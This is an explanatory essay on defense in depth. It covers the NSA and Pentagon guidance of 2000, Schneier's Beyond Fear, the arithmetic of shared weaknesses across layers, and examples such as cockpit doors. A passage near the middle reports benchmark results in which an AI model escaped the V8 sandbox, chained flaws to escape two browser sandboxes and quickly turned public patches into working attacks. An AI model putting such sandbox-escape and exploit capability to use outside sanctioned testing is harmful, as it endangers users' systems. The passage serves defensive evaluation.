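# Defense in Depth in Information Security: The NSA Guidance, Schneier's "Beyond Fear" and Zero Trust

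## What layered defense is and when layers add up

Defense in depth is the practice of protecting something with several different safeguards, so that no single failure is enough for an attacker to succeed. In computing, these safeguards include locks on server rooms, firewalls, passwords, encryption and the people who read the logs. The US National Security Agency (NSA) and the Department of Defense made it official guidance for computer networks around 2000, and the security technologist Bruce Schneier examined how layered defenses fail in his book *Beyond Fear* (2003). Critics later complained that many organizations had reduced the idea to guarding the edge of a network and trusting everything inside it. Designers responded with "zero trust" networks, which don't trust users just because they are inside. Much of the argument is about whether a second or third safeguard multiplies the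 protection of the first or merely repeats it.

### A payroll server and its layers

A small company might keep its payroll records on one server in a locked office and use a firewall, which filters network traffic according to rules, to separate its network from the internet. The boundary between an organization's network and the outside is called the perimeter.

Schneier defines most of the remaining terms in the first chapter of *Beyond Fear*, *All Security Involves Trade-offs*. The asset is what the defender wants to protect, here the payroll records. An attacker is anyone who intentionally acts against the asset in a way the defender considers unwarranted. The term is morally neutral, so it covers police officers storming a drug lord's hideout as well as a tiger trying to pry open a Land Rover. A countermeasure is a single safeguard, such as the office lock, the firewall or the metallic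 thread in a banknote.

A layer is a countermeasure, or a group of them, that an attacker must defeat in addition to the others. Suppose a company has a lock on its office door and a firewall on its network. These are two countermeasures, but each route has only one layer, because a thief who forces the door doesn't have to get past the firewall, and an intruder from the internet doesn't have to get past the lock. To add layers against the intruder, the company could require a login on the server itself and have the payroll database check separately who may read the records. Against the thief, it could add a steel cabinet or encrypt the disks so that they are unreadable if stolen.

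A list of safeguards shows little about how well an asset is protected until someone has traced the routes to it. Shirey (2007), in *Internet Security Glossary, Version 2*, defines defense in depth for information systems as layered and complementary mechanisms, arranged so that if an attacker defeats one, others still give protection. Shirey warns that a commander can see the layout of trenches and walls, but a computer network's topology is hard to map, and it is hard to be certain that no path bypasses every layer. The 1990s textbook *Building Internet Firewalls* makes a similar point in its section *Choke Point*, where it explains that an attacker has little reason to bother with a fortified front door when the kitchen door is wide open. Its examples of such openings are unsecured dial-up lines and second internet connections, including indirect ones through another company's network.

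### Where the term came from

In the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission's (NRC) *Defense in Depth*, the agency's historian Thomas Wellock traces the term to the French and German armies of the First World War, which built deep systems of connected trenches and strong points so that a breach of the front line would not become a breakthrough. The American military definition that Shirey quotes describes "mutually supporting defense positions designed to absorb and progressively weaken attack", which also let the commander maneuver the reserve. Nuclear engineers borrowed the term next. Wellock finds what appears to be their first use of it in 1958, at the Hanford plutonium works, and by 1965 the chairman of the Atomic Energy Commission was using it to explain civilian reactor safety to Congress.

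*Building Internet Firewalls* (O'Reilly, 1995) described defense in depth for computers about five years before the NSA's paper, although popular accounts often say that the NSA conceived it. The book's first edition has a section titled *Defense in Depth*, which recommends installing several mechanisms that back each other up, as a front door has both a doorknob lock and a deadbolt, and combining the firewall with well-secured machines and educated users.

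The phrase also appeared early within the Defense Department. *Defensive Information Warfare* (Alberts, 1996), a National Defense University book, proposed a "defense-in-depth" strategy against attacks on information systems, with three lines of defense, each stronger than the last. Basic defenses would stop everyday attacks, which were the great majority. The later lines would face only the few skilled and persistent adversaries, so intelligence and monitoring could concentrate on them. A year later, *Defense-In-Depth* (Wilson, 1997) was already contrasting the idea with "perimeter defense", because an attacker can work around any hardened point. Criticism of perimeter defense is therefore about as old as the use of "defense in depth" in computer security.

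### Accidents and attacks

Engineers also layer safeguards against accidents, but their reasoning may not fully apply to deliberate attacks. Schneier distinguishes safety, which is protection from unintentional harm, from security, which is protection from intentional acts. He concedes that the line is in some ways arbitrary, that he draws it to limit the scope of his book, and that safety is often more important because accidents far outnumber attacks. Many defenses serve both purposes. For example, a backup of the payroll records is equally useful whether a clerk or an attacker's worm deleted the original.

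Failures coincide differently when an adversary causes them. In the September issue of his newsletter *Crypto-Gram*, Schneier (2003) borrowed a contrast between Murphy and Satan from the security researcher Ross Anderson. In Murphy's world things go wrong at random, while in Satan's an intelligent adversary makes them go wrong at the worst possible time. A town can estimate how many fire stations it needs for the fires that normally break out, but an arsonist can set off more alarms than those stations can answer. Schneier also describes a colleague who was showing off his company's network security center and was confident that its team could handle any intrusion. The colleague had not considered what would happen if the hacker first phoned in a bomb threat to the building, until Schneier asked him.

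Suppose the payroll server's firewall loses its rules, the database check crashes and the person who reads the logs is out sick, all on the same night. Three unrelated accidents are very unlikely to coincide like this, but an attacker can make several layers fail together. He can empty the building with a phone call, or look for something that several safeguards depend on, such as an administrator's password. Accidents can also have a common cause (a power cut may disable both an alarm and an electronic lock), but an attacker deliberately searches for ways to make the layers fail together. Schneier notes that an attacker who has found a flaw can exploit it again and again.

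### The arithmetic of shared weaknesses

Suppose an intruder from the internet must pass the firewall, the server's login and the database's own check, and each of these layers misses 10% of attacks. If the layers are independent, meaning that the failure of one does not make the failure of another more likely, then 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1, or 0.1%, of attacks get past all three.

Layers can also share a weakness, such as a single flaw, credential or supplier whose failure defeats several of them at once. In this example, one administrator password opens all three layers, and the attacker has it in 2% of attacks. If each layer still misses 10% of attacks overall, it misses about 8.2% of the other 98% (0.02 + 0.98 × 0.082 ≈ 0.10). If the layers fail independently in those other attacks, the total share that gets through is 0.02 + 0.98 × 0.082³, or about 2.05%. That is about twenty times the share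 that gets through when the layers are fully independent. Someone who tested the layers one at a time would see no difference between the two systems.

| Layers, each missing 10% | Get through if independent | Get through with the shared password |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 10% |
| 2 | 1% | 2.65% |
| 3 | 0.1% | 2.05% |
| 4 | 0.01% | 2.00% |

A fourth layer that opens to the same password hardly helps, because the attacker has the password in 2% of attacks and would get through any number of such layers. The money would be better spent elsewhere. Halving the share of attacks in which the attacker has the password, from 2% to 1%, cuts the share that get past all three layers to about 1.07%. Even with the password share still at 2%, adding a fourth layer that does not depend on the password, such as a code from a separate hardware token, cuts the share that get past every layer to about 0.21%,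 even if the new layer also misses one attack in ten.

The general rule behind the table comes from reliability engineering. Littlewood and Strigini (2004), in *Redundancy and Diversity in Security*, apply it to a pair of intrusion detectors, programs that look for signs of an attack, but it holds for any two layers A and B:

P(both miss) = Q_A × Q_B + covariance

Q_A and Q_B are the average miss rates of the two layers. The covariance measures how much A and B tend to miss the same attacks. In the two-layer row above, the product is 1% and the shared password adds 1.65 percentage points. Littlewood and Strigini report that the covariance term was also much larger than the product in some experiments with separately written versions of the same software. They consider claims of independent failure rarely if ever correct, but the combined versions were still much more reliable on average than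 single ones.

Some of the confusion comes from the word "independent." Schneier uses it to mean that countermeasures are separate components, but separate components can still fail together. Littlewood and Strigini use the internet's root name servers, of which there were 13 spread over the world, to show how much the benefit of separate components depends on the attack. An attacker who has to guess a different password for each server faces roughly 13 times the work of breaking into one, but could get into all of them through a shared back door with hardly any extra work.

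Layers can stop more attacks together than they would if they failed independently. Suppose half of all attacks exploit software flaws and half use stolen passwords. One layer misses 20% of the software attacks and no password attacks, and another does the reverse. Each misses 10% of all attacks, but no attack gets past both. Littlewood and Strigini think such a perfect fit is unlikely in practice, but designers can work toward it by making each layer strongest against the attacks most likely to get past the others.

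*Building Internet Firewalls* gives two examples of layered defense. One adds a second packet filter that repeats the first filter's rules, in case the first lets something through. The other blocks mail traffic at the filter and also removes the mail programs from a machine that should not receive mail. The duplicate filter guards against a mistake in setting up the first one, but if both run the same software, one bug may open both. Removing the mail programs still works when the filtering software is broken, because no mail program is left to attack.

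### Repeated attempts, and the time to respond

Even the favorable figure of 0.1% applies only to a single try, but an attacker with a script can make a thousand. If the tries are independent, the chance that all of them fail is 0.999 to the power of 1,000, or about 37%, so the attacker has about a 63% chance of getting in at least once.

The 63% figure assumes that the tries are independent, and real ones seldom are. It is too high if an attacker sends the same failed attack to an unchanged program a thousand times, because the attack will keep failing, and too low if the attacker learns from every failure. The miss rates are averages over a mix of attacks that the attackers choose, so they are not fixed properties of the layers. The model also leaves out routes around the layers, partial successes, and the drawbacks of each added safeguard, including false alarms.

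Some security specialists go further and object to any use of probability for deliberate acts. Littlewood and Strigini answer that probability describes the uncertainty of the system's owner, who doesn't know what the attacker will do even if the attacker does. They admit that the estimates can be poor. There is plenty of data on vandalism by large crowds, but statistical extrapolation is close to impossible for a one-off attack by a hostile government. Their answer seems right, and it suggests using figures like those above to compare designs rather than to certify one. Over a wide range of assumed percentages, for example, a fourth layer with the old weakness adds almost no protection.

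Detection lowers an attacker's chance of success more than another barrier of the same kind would. If each try has a 0.1% chance of success, and one failed try in a hundred leads the company to notice the attacker and shut him out for good, his chance of ever getting in is about 9%, however long he keeps trying. Without detection, it approaches 100% as he continues. Detecting and shutting out the attacker corresponds to the role of the reserve in the military definition, where the forward positions slow the enemy down so that the reserve can come and deal with him.

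Winn Schwartau, a security writer, wrote in Times Higher Education that a network is secure if its protection lasts longer than the time needed to detect an attack plus the time needed to react. Building designers reason the same way. The US military handbook *MIL-HDBK-1013/1A* advises putting critical assets behind several barriers whose total delay, measured from the first point of detection, equals the guards' response time. Suppose a payroll server is in a steel cabinet that takes a thief five minutes to open, and a guard needs four minutes to arrive. With a sensor on the office door, the guard arrives in time. If the only sensor is inside the cabinet, the thief reaches the server before the guard sets out, even though the barriers are the same.

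Defenders have less time to respond on a network. Alberts observed in *Defensive Information Warfare* that damage can occur in an instant, and that the ability to detect an intrusion as it happened was very limited in 1996. He wanted systems that could respond automatically.

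## The NSA and Pentagon guidance of 2000

The American guidance on layered defense consists of three documents that differ in authority. In February 2000 the Joint Staff (2000), the military staff that supports the chairman of the Joint Chiefs, published an illustrated brochure for the people who defend military networks. On 16 June the Department of Defense (2000) made the strategy binding with policy memorandum 6-8510, which took effect immediately and overrode any conflicting policy in the field. The third document, the NSA's short paper *Defense in Depth*, is undated, but it refers readers to a glossary from September 2000, so it dates from that month or later. It recommends best practices to organizations in general and is not binding.

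All three present defense in depth as the way to achieve "information assurance", the Pentagon's term at the time for protecting information and systems, detecting attacks and restoring service.

### The castle

The Joint Staff explained the idea with the history of the medieval castle. An eleventh-century wooden keep on a mound could burn down. In the twelfth century, builders put up stone keeps behind a curtain wall, but the people inside had little chance to hit back. Castles therefore also acquired round towers and overhangs from which defenders could shoot at attackers and drop things on them. Thirteenth-century castles had a second wall and a wet ditch. The Joint Staff drew two principles from this history: add and strengthen barriers, and give the defenders means to fight back.

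Gary Jackson (2001), an engineer at the contractor SAIC who produced the brochure, called fighting back one of its key points in *RE: CRYPTO-GRAM*, a mailing-list response to Schneier's newsletter. On a network, fighting back starts with noticing the intrusion and limiting the damage. The Joint Staff listed isolating the affected systems, legal action and even counterattack among the later options. The brochure also recommends watching insiders, as castle garrisons did because besiegers often tried treachery.

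### People, technology and operations

The NSA divides defense in depth into three areas, which are people, technology and operations. The first covers commitment from senior managers, training, and control over who may enter sensitive buildings. Technology includes buying products that a reputable third party has tested. Operations is the daily work of installing patches, managing cryptographic keys, watching for intrusions and restoring services. The NSA also tells organizations to follow a cycle of "Protect, Detect, and React", because they should expect attacks and be ready to recover from them.

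The guidance puts technical defenses in four places, called focus areas. Suppose the payroll server from the earlier example belongs to a military base. The base's local network is an enclave, meaning a computing environment under one authority and one security policy.

- Encryption protects the payroll data on the long-distance networks between bases.
- A firewall and an intrusion detector guard the enclave boundary.
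- Access controls on the server and the clerks' workstations defend the computing environment.
- A supporting infrastructure issues the keys and analyzes reports of intrusions from many bases.

### Five classes of attack

The NSA paper lists five classes of attack and gives examples of a first and second line of defense against each.

| Class of attack | First line of defense | Second line of defense |
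|---|---|---|
| Passive: eavesdropping on communications | Encryption of links and networks, and concealment of traffic patterns | Applications with their own security features |
| Active: breaking in over the network | Defenses at the enclave boundary | Defenses of the computing environment |
| Insider: abuse by someone with authorized access | Physical and personnel security | Authenticated access controls and audit |
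| Close-in: getting physically near the equipment | Physical and personnel security | Technical surveillance countermeasures, such as searches for listening devices |
| Distribution: tampering with hardware or software before delivery | Trusted software development and distribution | Integrity controls while the software runs |

The enclave boundary appears in only one of the five rows, so a better firewall would strengthen the first line of defense against active attacks but not the other four first lines.

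The two lines of defense in the last row can back each other up, but a single attack can also defeat both. Suppose an attacker tries to hide a malicious function in an update to the payroll program. If he swaps the file on its way to the base, the supplier's digital signature won't match and the base should reject the update. If a careless administrator installs it anyway, a monitoring program may detect that the files differ from the approved version. But if the attacker tampers with the program at the supplier before anyone signs it, the signature is valid and the record of approved files describes the tampered program, so both checks pass. A control that restricts which machines the payroll program may contact could still limit the damage, because it doesn't depend on the supplier's copy being clean.

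### What a second layer must add

According to the NSA, each defensive mechanism between the adversary and the target must present "unique obstacles" and should combine protection with detection. Detection increases the attacker's risk, while the obstacles reduce his chance of success or make a successful attack unaffordable. The Joint Staff had already warned that using the same method on successive barriers may not work against a variety of attacks. It advised defenders to balance the weaknesses of one safeguard with the strengths of another.

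The NSA's example fits this rule rather badly. The NSA recommends nested firewalls, each with an intrusion detector, at the outer and inner boundaries of a network. The inner firewall may apply finer rules, which would make it different from the outer one, but two firewalls of the same make have the same problem as the duplicate packet filters described earlier. The NSA gives no test for whether an obstacle is unique. The Department of Defense is even less strict and defines the mechanisms of a layered defense as "additive in nature", although some layers add little, as in the shared-password example.

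The Joint Staff required that safeguards not conflict with each other or burden users so much that they hamper vital operations. Even the safeguards in the NSA's table can conflict. Encryption is the first line of defense against eavesdroppers, but an intrusion detector at the network boundary can't read a message that stays encrypted until it reaches the server. The designer must either decrypt the traffic at the boundary, which lets an eavesdropper inside the network read it, or move the detection to the server.

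### Robustness and shared risk

The Department of Defense also required each safeguard to meet one of three levels of robustness, which it defined as the strength of a mechanism together with the confidence that it works as intended. The levels applied when information crossed a public network, or when people not authorized to access that information could reach the system.

High robustness, for classified information, requires NSA-certified cryptography and products, with users' private keys held in hardware tokens. Unclassified national security systems need at least medium robustness, which also requires hardware tokens but allows cryptography validated under the standards of NIST, the civilian standards agency. Basic robustness, for other sensitive information, is equivalent to good commercial practice, and users may keep private keys in software on their workstations. The department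 noted that "high" is a relative term, since the technology of the day could have provided stronger protection at a cost far beyond acceptable budgets.

These levels describe individual components, and two very robust components can still depend on the same thing. The NSA recommends a key management infrastructure that supports all the other security technologies, and acknowledges that such infrastructures are "lucrative targets". An attacker who could issue himself valid credentials might be in the same position as one with the shared administrator password. The NSA recommends making the infrastructure highly resistant to attack, which makes that failure less likely but does not limit its consequences.

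A weak system also endangers the systems that trust it. The Joint Staff called this a shared-risk environment, and the department required whoever connects two systems to ensure that the vulnerabilities of one do not undermine the protection of the other. The department's definition of defense in depth states that no system is adequately secure unless all the systems connected to it are. Taken literally, this standard is close to impossible to meet on a worldwide military network. In practice the policy relied on formal approval of connections and on isolating publicly accessible web servers from all other systems.

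### How much to trust the inside

The guidance requires defenses inside the network. The department demands at least basic protection for every workstation and server in an enclave, and wants defenses against trusted people and systems that turn hostile. Its list of threats includes attackers who start inside the network's protective boundary.

Yet the NSA also advises that stronger mechanisms are often more effective and practical at the network boundary than at the user's desktop. It doesn't explain why, but an organization may have only a few gateways, run by specialists, and thousands of desktops used by everyone else. The department also expected the boundary to protect machines that could not defend themselves because of technical or configuration problems.

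Under Section 5.2 of the memorandum's implementation guidance, a system on a protected backbone between secure enclaves may not need additional mechanisms for authentication and access control. The department's robustness tables are based on similar reasoning. For example, access to a server with mission-critical information generally calls for medium robustness, but only basic robustness on a physically isolated network.

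This saves money, and the department did tell designers always to consider more robust solutions. But it makes the inner defense depend on the outer one. If designers omit a check from a system because the enclaves are secure, an intruder who takes over one enclave faces no further check on that system. That is hard to reconcile with the shared-risk rule, under which one party's weakness puts everyone at risk, and the NSA's later zero-trust guidance does not relax checks for being on a protected network. Spending the whole budget on firewalls would have gone against most of the guidance of 2000, but a manager could have cited this part to justify it.

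### Do the layers really differ?

None of the three documents provides measurements showing that layers built this way fail on different attacks. In 2004, Littlewood and Strigini found a similar gap in the research on diverse defenses. For example, one group had declared its design immune to common failures because it supported different programming languages and platforms. Littlewood and Strigini object that this describes what the designers intended, not how well the design works.

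Littlewood and Strigini distinguish several ways to make layers differ. Designers can keep the layers apart, for instance on separate machines. They can use different components, hoping these will have different flaws. Or they can choose each layer to cover the others' weak spots, which is closest to what the Joint Staff recommended. This last approach requires knowing what each layer misses, so Littlewood and Strigini want evaluators to report results by type of attack. They complain that published tests of intrusion detectors often give only an average.

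A small example shows why the average misleads. Suppose 80% of attacks come over the network and 20% from insiders. The existing firewall misses 5% of the network attacks and all of the insider attacks, or 24% overall. The company can add a second firewall from another maker, with the same miss rates, or access controls on the server, which miss 20% of network attacks and 30% of insider attacks. If two layers fail independently within each class of attack, the share that gets past both is:

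P(both miss) = sum over classes of (share of attacks in the class × first layer's miss rate × second layer's miss rate)

| Second layer | Misses on its own | Gets past both layers |
|---|---|---|
| Another firewall | 24% | 20.2% |
| Access controls on the server | 22% | 6.8% |

On their own the two candidates look almost equally good, but the second firewall leaves about three times as many successful attacks. This comparison doesn't depend much on assuming independence within each class. Two layers together can never miss more attacks of a given class than the better layer misses alone, so the firewall and the access controls together let through at most 10%. The NSA's table of attack classes is a reasonable starting point for such a comparison, although it includes no miss rates.

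Littlewood and Strigini also cite an experiment in which different procedures for finding software faults, used together, did better than they would have if their failures were independent. But programmers who introduce faults aren't trying to defeat the procedures, so the result may not apply to attackers.

In more recent tests, AI models attacked a second layer of defense after the first had failed. *Measuring LLMs' ability to develop exploits* (Cheng, Lucas and colleagues, 2026) reports results from ExploitBench, a benchmark by researchers at Carnegie Mellon University and the security company Bugcrowd. The researchers gave AI models 41 known flaws, all since patched, in V8, the JavaScript engine in the Chrome browser. V8 has a sandbox, a second layer meant to contain attacks that exploit such flaws.

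All the models could reach or trigger the flaws, but only Claude Mythos Preview, a model from the AI company Anthropic, could reliably escape the sandbox. Over six attempts at each flaw, it gained full control of the V8 process on 21 of the 41. No other model did so in the same setup, though one succeeded on two flaws with its own proprietary tools. The sandbox stopped nearly every attacker in the test but failed against the strongest on about half the flaws, a difference that a single miss rate for the layer would hide. Controlling the V8 process roughly amounts to controlling one browser tab, so an attacker would still have to get past other defenses to take over the computer.

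Tests run with such defenses turned off provide much less evidence about layering. In a second benchmark, ExploitGym, with the optional security mitigations off, Mythos Preview used the intended flaw to break into 157 of 898 targets within two hours. The two benchmarks use different flaws and limits, so subtracting one success rate from the other would not show how much the mitigations contribute. The same caution applies to the Firefox test in *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview’s cybersecurity capabilities* (Carlini, Cheng and colleagues, 2026), where the model produced 181 working attacks on a test version without the browser's process sandbox or other layered defenses.

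Those defenses can still be overcome. Carlini and colleagues also report that the model combined four flaws into a browser attack that escaped two different sandboxes. Even layers with no flaw in common give limited protection against an attacker who can find a separate way through each.

### When effort becomes cheap

The NSA's hope of making successful attacks unaffordable depends on what an attack costs the attacker. A published software patch shows attackers where the flaw was, and they can then attack machines that have not yet been patched. According to Carlini and colleagues, a skilled researcher has historically needed days to weeks to turn such public information into a working attack. They describe two cases in which Mythos Preview did so on its own after an initial prompt, one in half a day for less than $1,000 and the other in less than a day for less than $2,000.

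A safeguard that works mainly by making an attack tedious loses much of its value when a machine can do the tedious work. A safeguard that requires a secret key should remain more effective, because extra effort helps little without the key. But the software that checks the key may have flaws, and Carlini and colleagues report that the model found some in widely used cryptography libraries.

Delay can still be useful if the defenders act in time. In *Defense in Depth* (2019), Andrew Lohn of the RAND Corporation developed a mathematical theory of layers that block attackers and layers that delay them. His fairly optimistic conclusions were that the number of defenses needed grows more slowly than the number of attackers, and that defenders don't necessarily have to act as quickly as attackers do. But defenders with a slow routine can use up the whole delay. A company that installs patches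 every week is usually safe from an attack on a newly patched flaw if the attack takes two weeks to develop, but may be exposed for most of the week if it takes half a day.

Carlini and colleagues advise organizations to install security updates faster, automatically where possible, and to use AI models for much of the work of sorting alerts and investigating incidents. They expect AI to help defenders more than attackers in the long run, after a difficult transition. The British government's AI Security Institute (AISI) found in its own tests that Mythos Preview can exploit poorly secured systems. It recommends regular updates, robust access controls, careful configuration and comprehensive logging. The NSA had already recommended most of these measures in its paper.

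## Schneier's "Beyond Fear": how security fails

Schneier published *Beyond Fear* in September 2003, two years after the attacks of September 11. He wrote it for anyone who has to judge a security measure, whereas the NSA and the Pentagon had written for people who run networks. Many of his examples come from airports, banks and homes. In the opening chapter, *All Security Involves Trade-offs*, he says the principles of computer security apply to security in general, though he suspects few of his colleagues agree.

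The book grew partly out of Schneier's disappointment with encryption. In the 1990s he was a well-known cipher designer who believed that strong ciphers would guarantee privacy. *Homeland Insecurity*, Mann's (2002) profile of Schneier for The Atlantic, describes how the FBI got around the encryption on a crucial file belonging to Nicodemo Scarfo, a suspected gambling boss. Agents put a logger on his computer that recorded his passphrase as he typed it, so they didn't have to break the cipher.

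### The weakest link

In *Bruce Schneier*, an interview by Scott Berinato for the magazine CSO, Schneier compares security to a chain and complains that better cryptography often just strengthens the strongest link.

The image of a chain describes an attacker's choice between routes, not the layers along one route, so it can mislead someone who is counting layers. Suppose 0.1% of attacks from the internet reach the payroll server, but burglary succeeds 5% of the time. An attacker who can do either will choose burglary, and adding another layer to the network leaves the chance of success at 5%.

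Strengthening one link can also lead attackers to use a more harmful method. In *Security Risks of Biometrics* (2005), Schneier quotes a passage about Russia from his book, where he says that devices to stop thieves from hot-wiring cars were common and carjackings had increased. Fewer cars may have been stolen, but drivers were in more danger. He was writing about a gang in Malaysia that cut off a man's finger to get past the fingerprint lock on his Mercedes. Neither story proves how much of the violence the devices caused, but a defender who counts only stolen cars would miss that violence.

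A reader's notes on *Beyond Fear*, which begin with the heading *All Security Involves Trade-offs*, list three remedies for weak links: defense in depth, compartments and choke points. Compartments put a wall around each building instead of one around the city. A choke point forces everyone through a narrow entrance that guards can watch. Schneier had already recommended all three in *Secrets and Lies* (2000), according to the list of principles in *The Security Processes*.

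Compartments limit what an attacker gets, but they don't make a break-in less likely. A tourist who splits his cash between a wallet and a hidden pouch is just as likely to meet a pickpocket, but he stands to lose less. The drawback of choke points is that they gather people in one place. According to *Review of Beyond Fear*, Schneier noticed that the best place to explode a bomb at an airport would be the long line at the security checkpoint.

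### Class breaks

A class break is an attack that defeats every copy of a system. The reader's notes give the example of Connecticut Turnpike tokens, which were worth 17.5 cents but also opened New York subway turnstiles, where the fare was 90 cents. The same company made both tokens.

Computers make class breaks far more damaging. Schneier told Joab Jackson (2003), in *Perspectives from the Field*, that a burglar has to drive to each house, while a hacker can write one tool that breaks into millions of machines from the other side of the world. Other people can then use the tool without understanding it.

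Suppose 100 companies each have a 1% chance per year that someone breaks their firewall. On average, one firewall breaks per year, whatever products they use. If the companies use 100 products that fail independently, at least one firewall breaks in about 63% of years, and more than five almost never break in the same year. If they all use the same product and share its flaws, no firewall breaks in 99 years out of 100, and all 100 break in the remaining year. Each company's risk is the same in both cases, so none has much reason to pay extra for an unusual product. In practice, a popular product may also attract more attackers.

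The security reviewer Rob Slade doubted that the term "class break" was needed. In his review, *Beyond Fear, Bruce Schneier*, he objects that it mixes several established ideas, including defense in depth and the single point of failure. The ideas do overlap, but a class break opens the same layer around many assets, whereas the shared administrator password described earlier opens several layers around one asset. A company with two identical firewalls in a row is exposed to both problems.

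### Brittle and resilient failure

Schneier calls a system brittle if a small failure spreads and causes a large one. A resilient system contains the failure and keeps most of its protection. He told Joab Jackson that Microsoft Windows was brittle because a small insecurity could break the whole machine and often the network, while the credit card system could tolerate all sorts of fraud and still make money.

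Mann saw an example of a brittle system a couple of months after September 11, while checking in at Seattle-Tacoma airport. Someone ran through a metal detector and disappeared onto the subway that connects the terminals. The authorities quickly identified him as a concession-stand worker, but they still had to empty every terminal and screen everyone again, including passengers who had already boarded. Dozens of planes waited, and flights across the country ran late.

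A better metal detector would not have helped, because one person could still mix with everyone who had already passed screening. Mann suggests a button beside the X-ray machines that stops the subway or, better still, screening at the departure gates, as some European airports do. With gate screening, a breach would affect only one group of passengers. Screening at every gate would presumably need more machines and staff, so the airport would pay for this resilience every day to avoid an occasional evacuation.

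Google describes a software system built on the same principle. Its App Engine service ran programs written by strangers on the same infrastructure as Google's own. The engineers removed risky functions and audited the code, but assumed that some of these defenses would fail, so they confined the programs in a sandbox. A second sandbox watched for unexpected requests to the operating system, stopped any program that made them and raised an alarm. Over five years the team caught a few people exploiting flaws, all of them security researchers, and the sandboxes contained them. The evidence is limited, since it involves only a few friendly attackers and comes from the system's owner, but it describes layers that held after others had failed.

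Slade's most useful objection is that Schneier hurries over the difference between "fail-safe" and "fail-secure" and doesn't stress enough that the two often conflict. An electric door lock that opens in a power cut lets people escape from a fire, but it also lets a thief in. One that stays locked keeps the thief out but may trap people inside. The reader's notes include the 1903 Iroquois Theater fire in Chicago, which killed 603 people. The owners had trusted a supposedly fireproof curtain and installed no sprinklers. The curtain snagged on a light, and the exits were locked or hard to open. A designer who wants a "resilient" system still has to decide whether he is protecting the people inside or the property before he can choose how a door should fail.

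### Why secrets make a system brittle

Mann traces the idea of brittle security to Auguste Kerckhoffs, a nineteenth-century linguist and cryptographer. Kerckhoffs held that a cipher should remain secure even if the enemy learns exactly how it works. Modern cryptographers publish their methods and keep only the key secret. Schneier extends the principle to all security, arguing that every secret is another point where the system can fail.

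A key is also a secret, but one the defender can easily replace. According to the reader's notes, Schneier singles out secrets that are hard to change or that a whole system shares. A bank can cancel a stolen card number and issue a new one, but it can't replace a customer's thumbprint. Airport screening procedures are also slow to change, and every airport uses them.

Schneier prefers measures that work even when attackers know about them. Hijackers, for example, gain little from knowing that the cockpit door is strong and the passengers will fight back. He also dislikes secrecy for political reasons. In an extract in the Berkman Klein Center's *Beyond Fear*, he says secrecy conceals abuse and denies people the information they need to judge a measure.

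Still, he told Berinato that secrecy works "to a point", and his list of principles from 2000 includes unpredictability. If a guard varies his rounds each night, an attacker who learns one night's route can use it only that night. Hiding how a system works does little harm if the system would remain secure if exposed. The danger is that the owner may rely on secrecy instead of fixing flaws.

### Detection and response

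Like the NSA, Schneier combines prevention with detection and response. He told Joab Jackson that if a company monitors its network at enough points, it will catch an intruder regardless of which flaw he used. Schneier had founded Counterpane, which sold such monitoring. His claim is too strong, because an intruder with a clerk's stolen password may look like the clerk. Detection still has an advantage over a barrier, though, since the defender doesn't need to know about the flaw in advance.

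Attackers can also defeat a working detector by triggering it repeatedly until the defenders switch it off. In a story from the reader's notes, Afghan rebels threw a rabbit over the fence of a Soviet base at night. The alarms went off, and the soldiers found that they had killed a rabbit. The rebels did this again on later nights until the soldiers switched off the sensors, and then the rebels could get in.

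Schneier would rather rely on alert people. In December 1999 customs agent Diana Dean stopped Ahmed Ressam because he seemed "hinky", and officers found a bomb in his car. The computer had already cleared his false identity. In *Outside View*, on security at the baseball World Series, he recommends trained officers to watch the crowd for odd behavior.

The US government tried this on a large scale with poor results. The Transportation Security Administration (TSA), which screens air passengers, employed more than 2,800 people to watch for signs of stress or deception and spent about $878 million on the program from 2007 through 2012. John Roth, the inspector general of the Department of Homeland Security, told Congress that the TSA could not show that the program was cost-effective. Roth (2015), in *TSA*, also cites the Government Accountability Office, which reviewed more than 400 studies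 and concluded that the behavioral signs might not identify dangerous people. Ressam's arrest shows that an observant officer can catch someone whom a computer missed, but not how often officers miss people or how many innocent travelers they stop.

### Five questions about a cockpit door

Schneier tests any security measure with five questions. What assets are you trying to protect? What are the risks to them? How well does the measure reduce those risks? What new risks does it cause? What else does it cost? He then weighs the benefit against the new risks and costs. Reinforced cockpit doors are a good test case because he considered them one of the few sensible ideas to come out of September 11.

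The assets are the people on board and anyone on the ground whom the aircraft might hit. Before 2001, crews facing a hijacker expected to land and negotiate. The September 11 attacks added the risk that the hijacker would fly the plane himself. A strong cockpit door reduces that risk however he got on board and whatever weapon he has. It therefore still works after the checkpoint has failed, though it doesn't protect against a bomb in the hold.

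The fourth question is harder to answer. In 2002 Mann counted reinforced cockpit doors among the measures unlikely to make planes less secure if they failed. On 24 March 2015 the captain of Germanwings Flight 9525 left the cockpit, and the co-pilot, Andreas Lubitz, locked him out and flew the plane into the French Alps. The captain could not break down the door, and all 150 people on board died. Crew members could request entry with an emergency code, but a switch inside the cockpit overrode it. The switch was meant to keep out a hijacker who had forced someone to reveal the code.

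The door worked as its designers intended, but for the wrong person, so the fourth question has to cover what happens both when a measure works and when it breaks. According to the reader's notes, Schneier's advice on trusted people includes having them watch each other. Within days of the crash, Europe's aviation regulator recommended that two crew members always be in the cockpit, as US airlines already required. The second person may be able to open the door, though a flight attendant might not be able to overpower a pilot.

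The engineer Mark Stewart and the political scientist John Mueller estimated in 2008 that reinforced doors cost about $800,000 for each life they save, and federal air marshals about $180 million. Both estimates depend on assumptions about the number of attacks and the share each layer would stop, but the gap is more than 200-fold, so the doors would still be more cost-effective even if the assumptions were quite far off.

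The doors still seem worth having. The September 11 attacks killed about 3,000 people, about as many as 20 crashes like Germanwings would. But nobody can count the hijackings that the doors prevented, so their benefit is harder to measure than the deaths in the Alps. Schneier acknowledges the general problem in his first chapter, where he says that if the September 11 attacks had failed, we might not have known whether good security or something unrelated had stopped them.

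### Security theater and the stadium

Security theater means measures that make people feel safer while doing little or nothing to reduce risk. Schneier complained to Berinato about the confiscation of pocketknives from airline passengers, among other things. The computer scientist Ed Felten agreed with the criticism in Mann's profile. In Princeton CITP's *Homeland Insecurity*, he added that people who know new technologies are unreliable still tend to assume that intrusive ones, such as iris scanners, will work.

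Face recognition is the book's main numerical example. Police tried it at the Super Bowl in Tampa in January 2001. The cameras scanned about 100,000 people and, according to the Los Angeles Times (2001), identified 19 with criminal histories, none of them significant. *Review of Beyond Fear* gives Schneier's figures for a much better system at a Tampa football game. That system is 99.9% accurate and has photographs of all known terrorists, yet it raises 75 false alarms per game and finds one real terrorist every 133 games.

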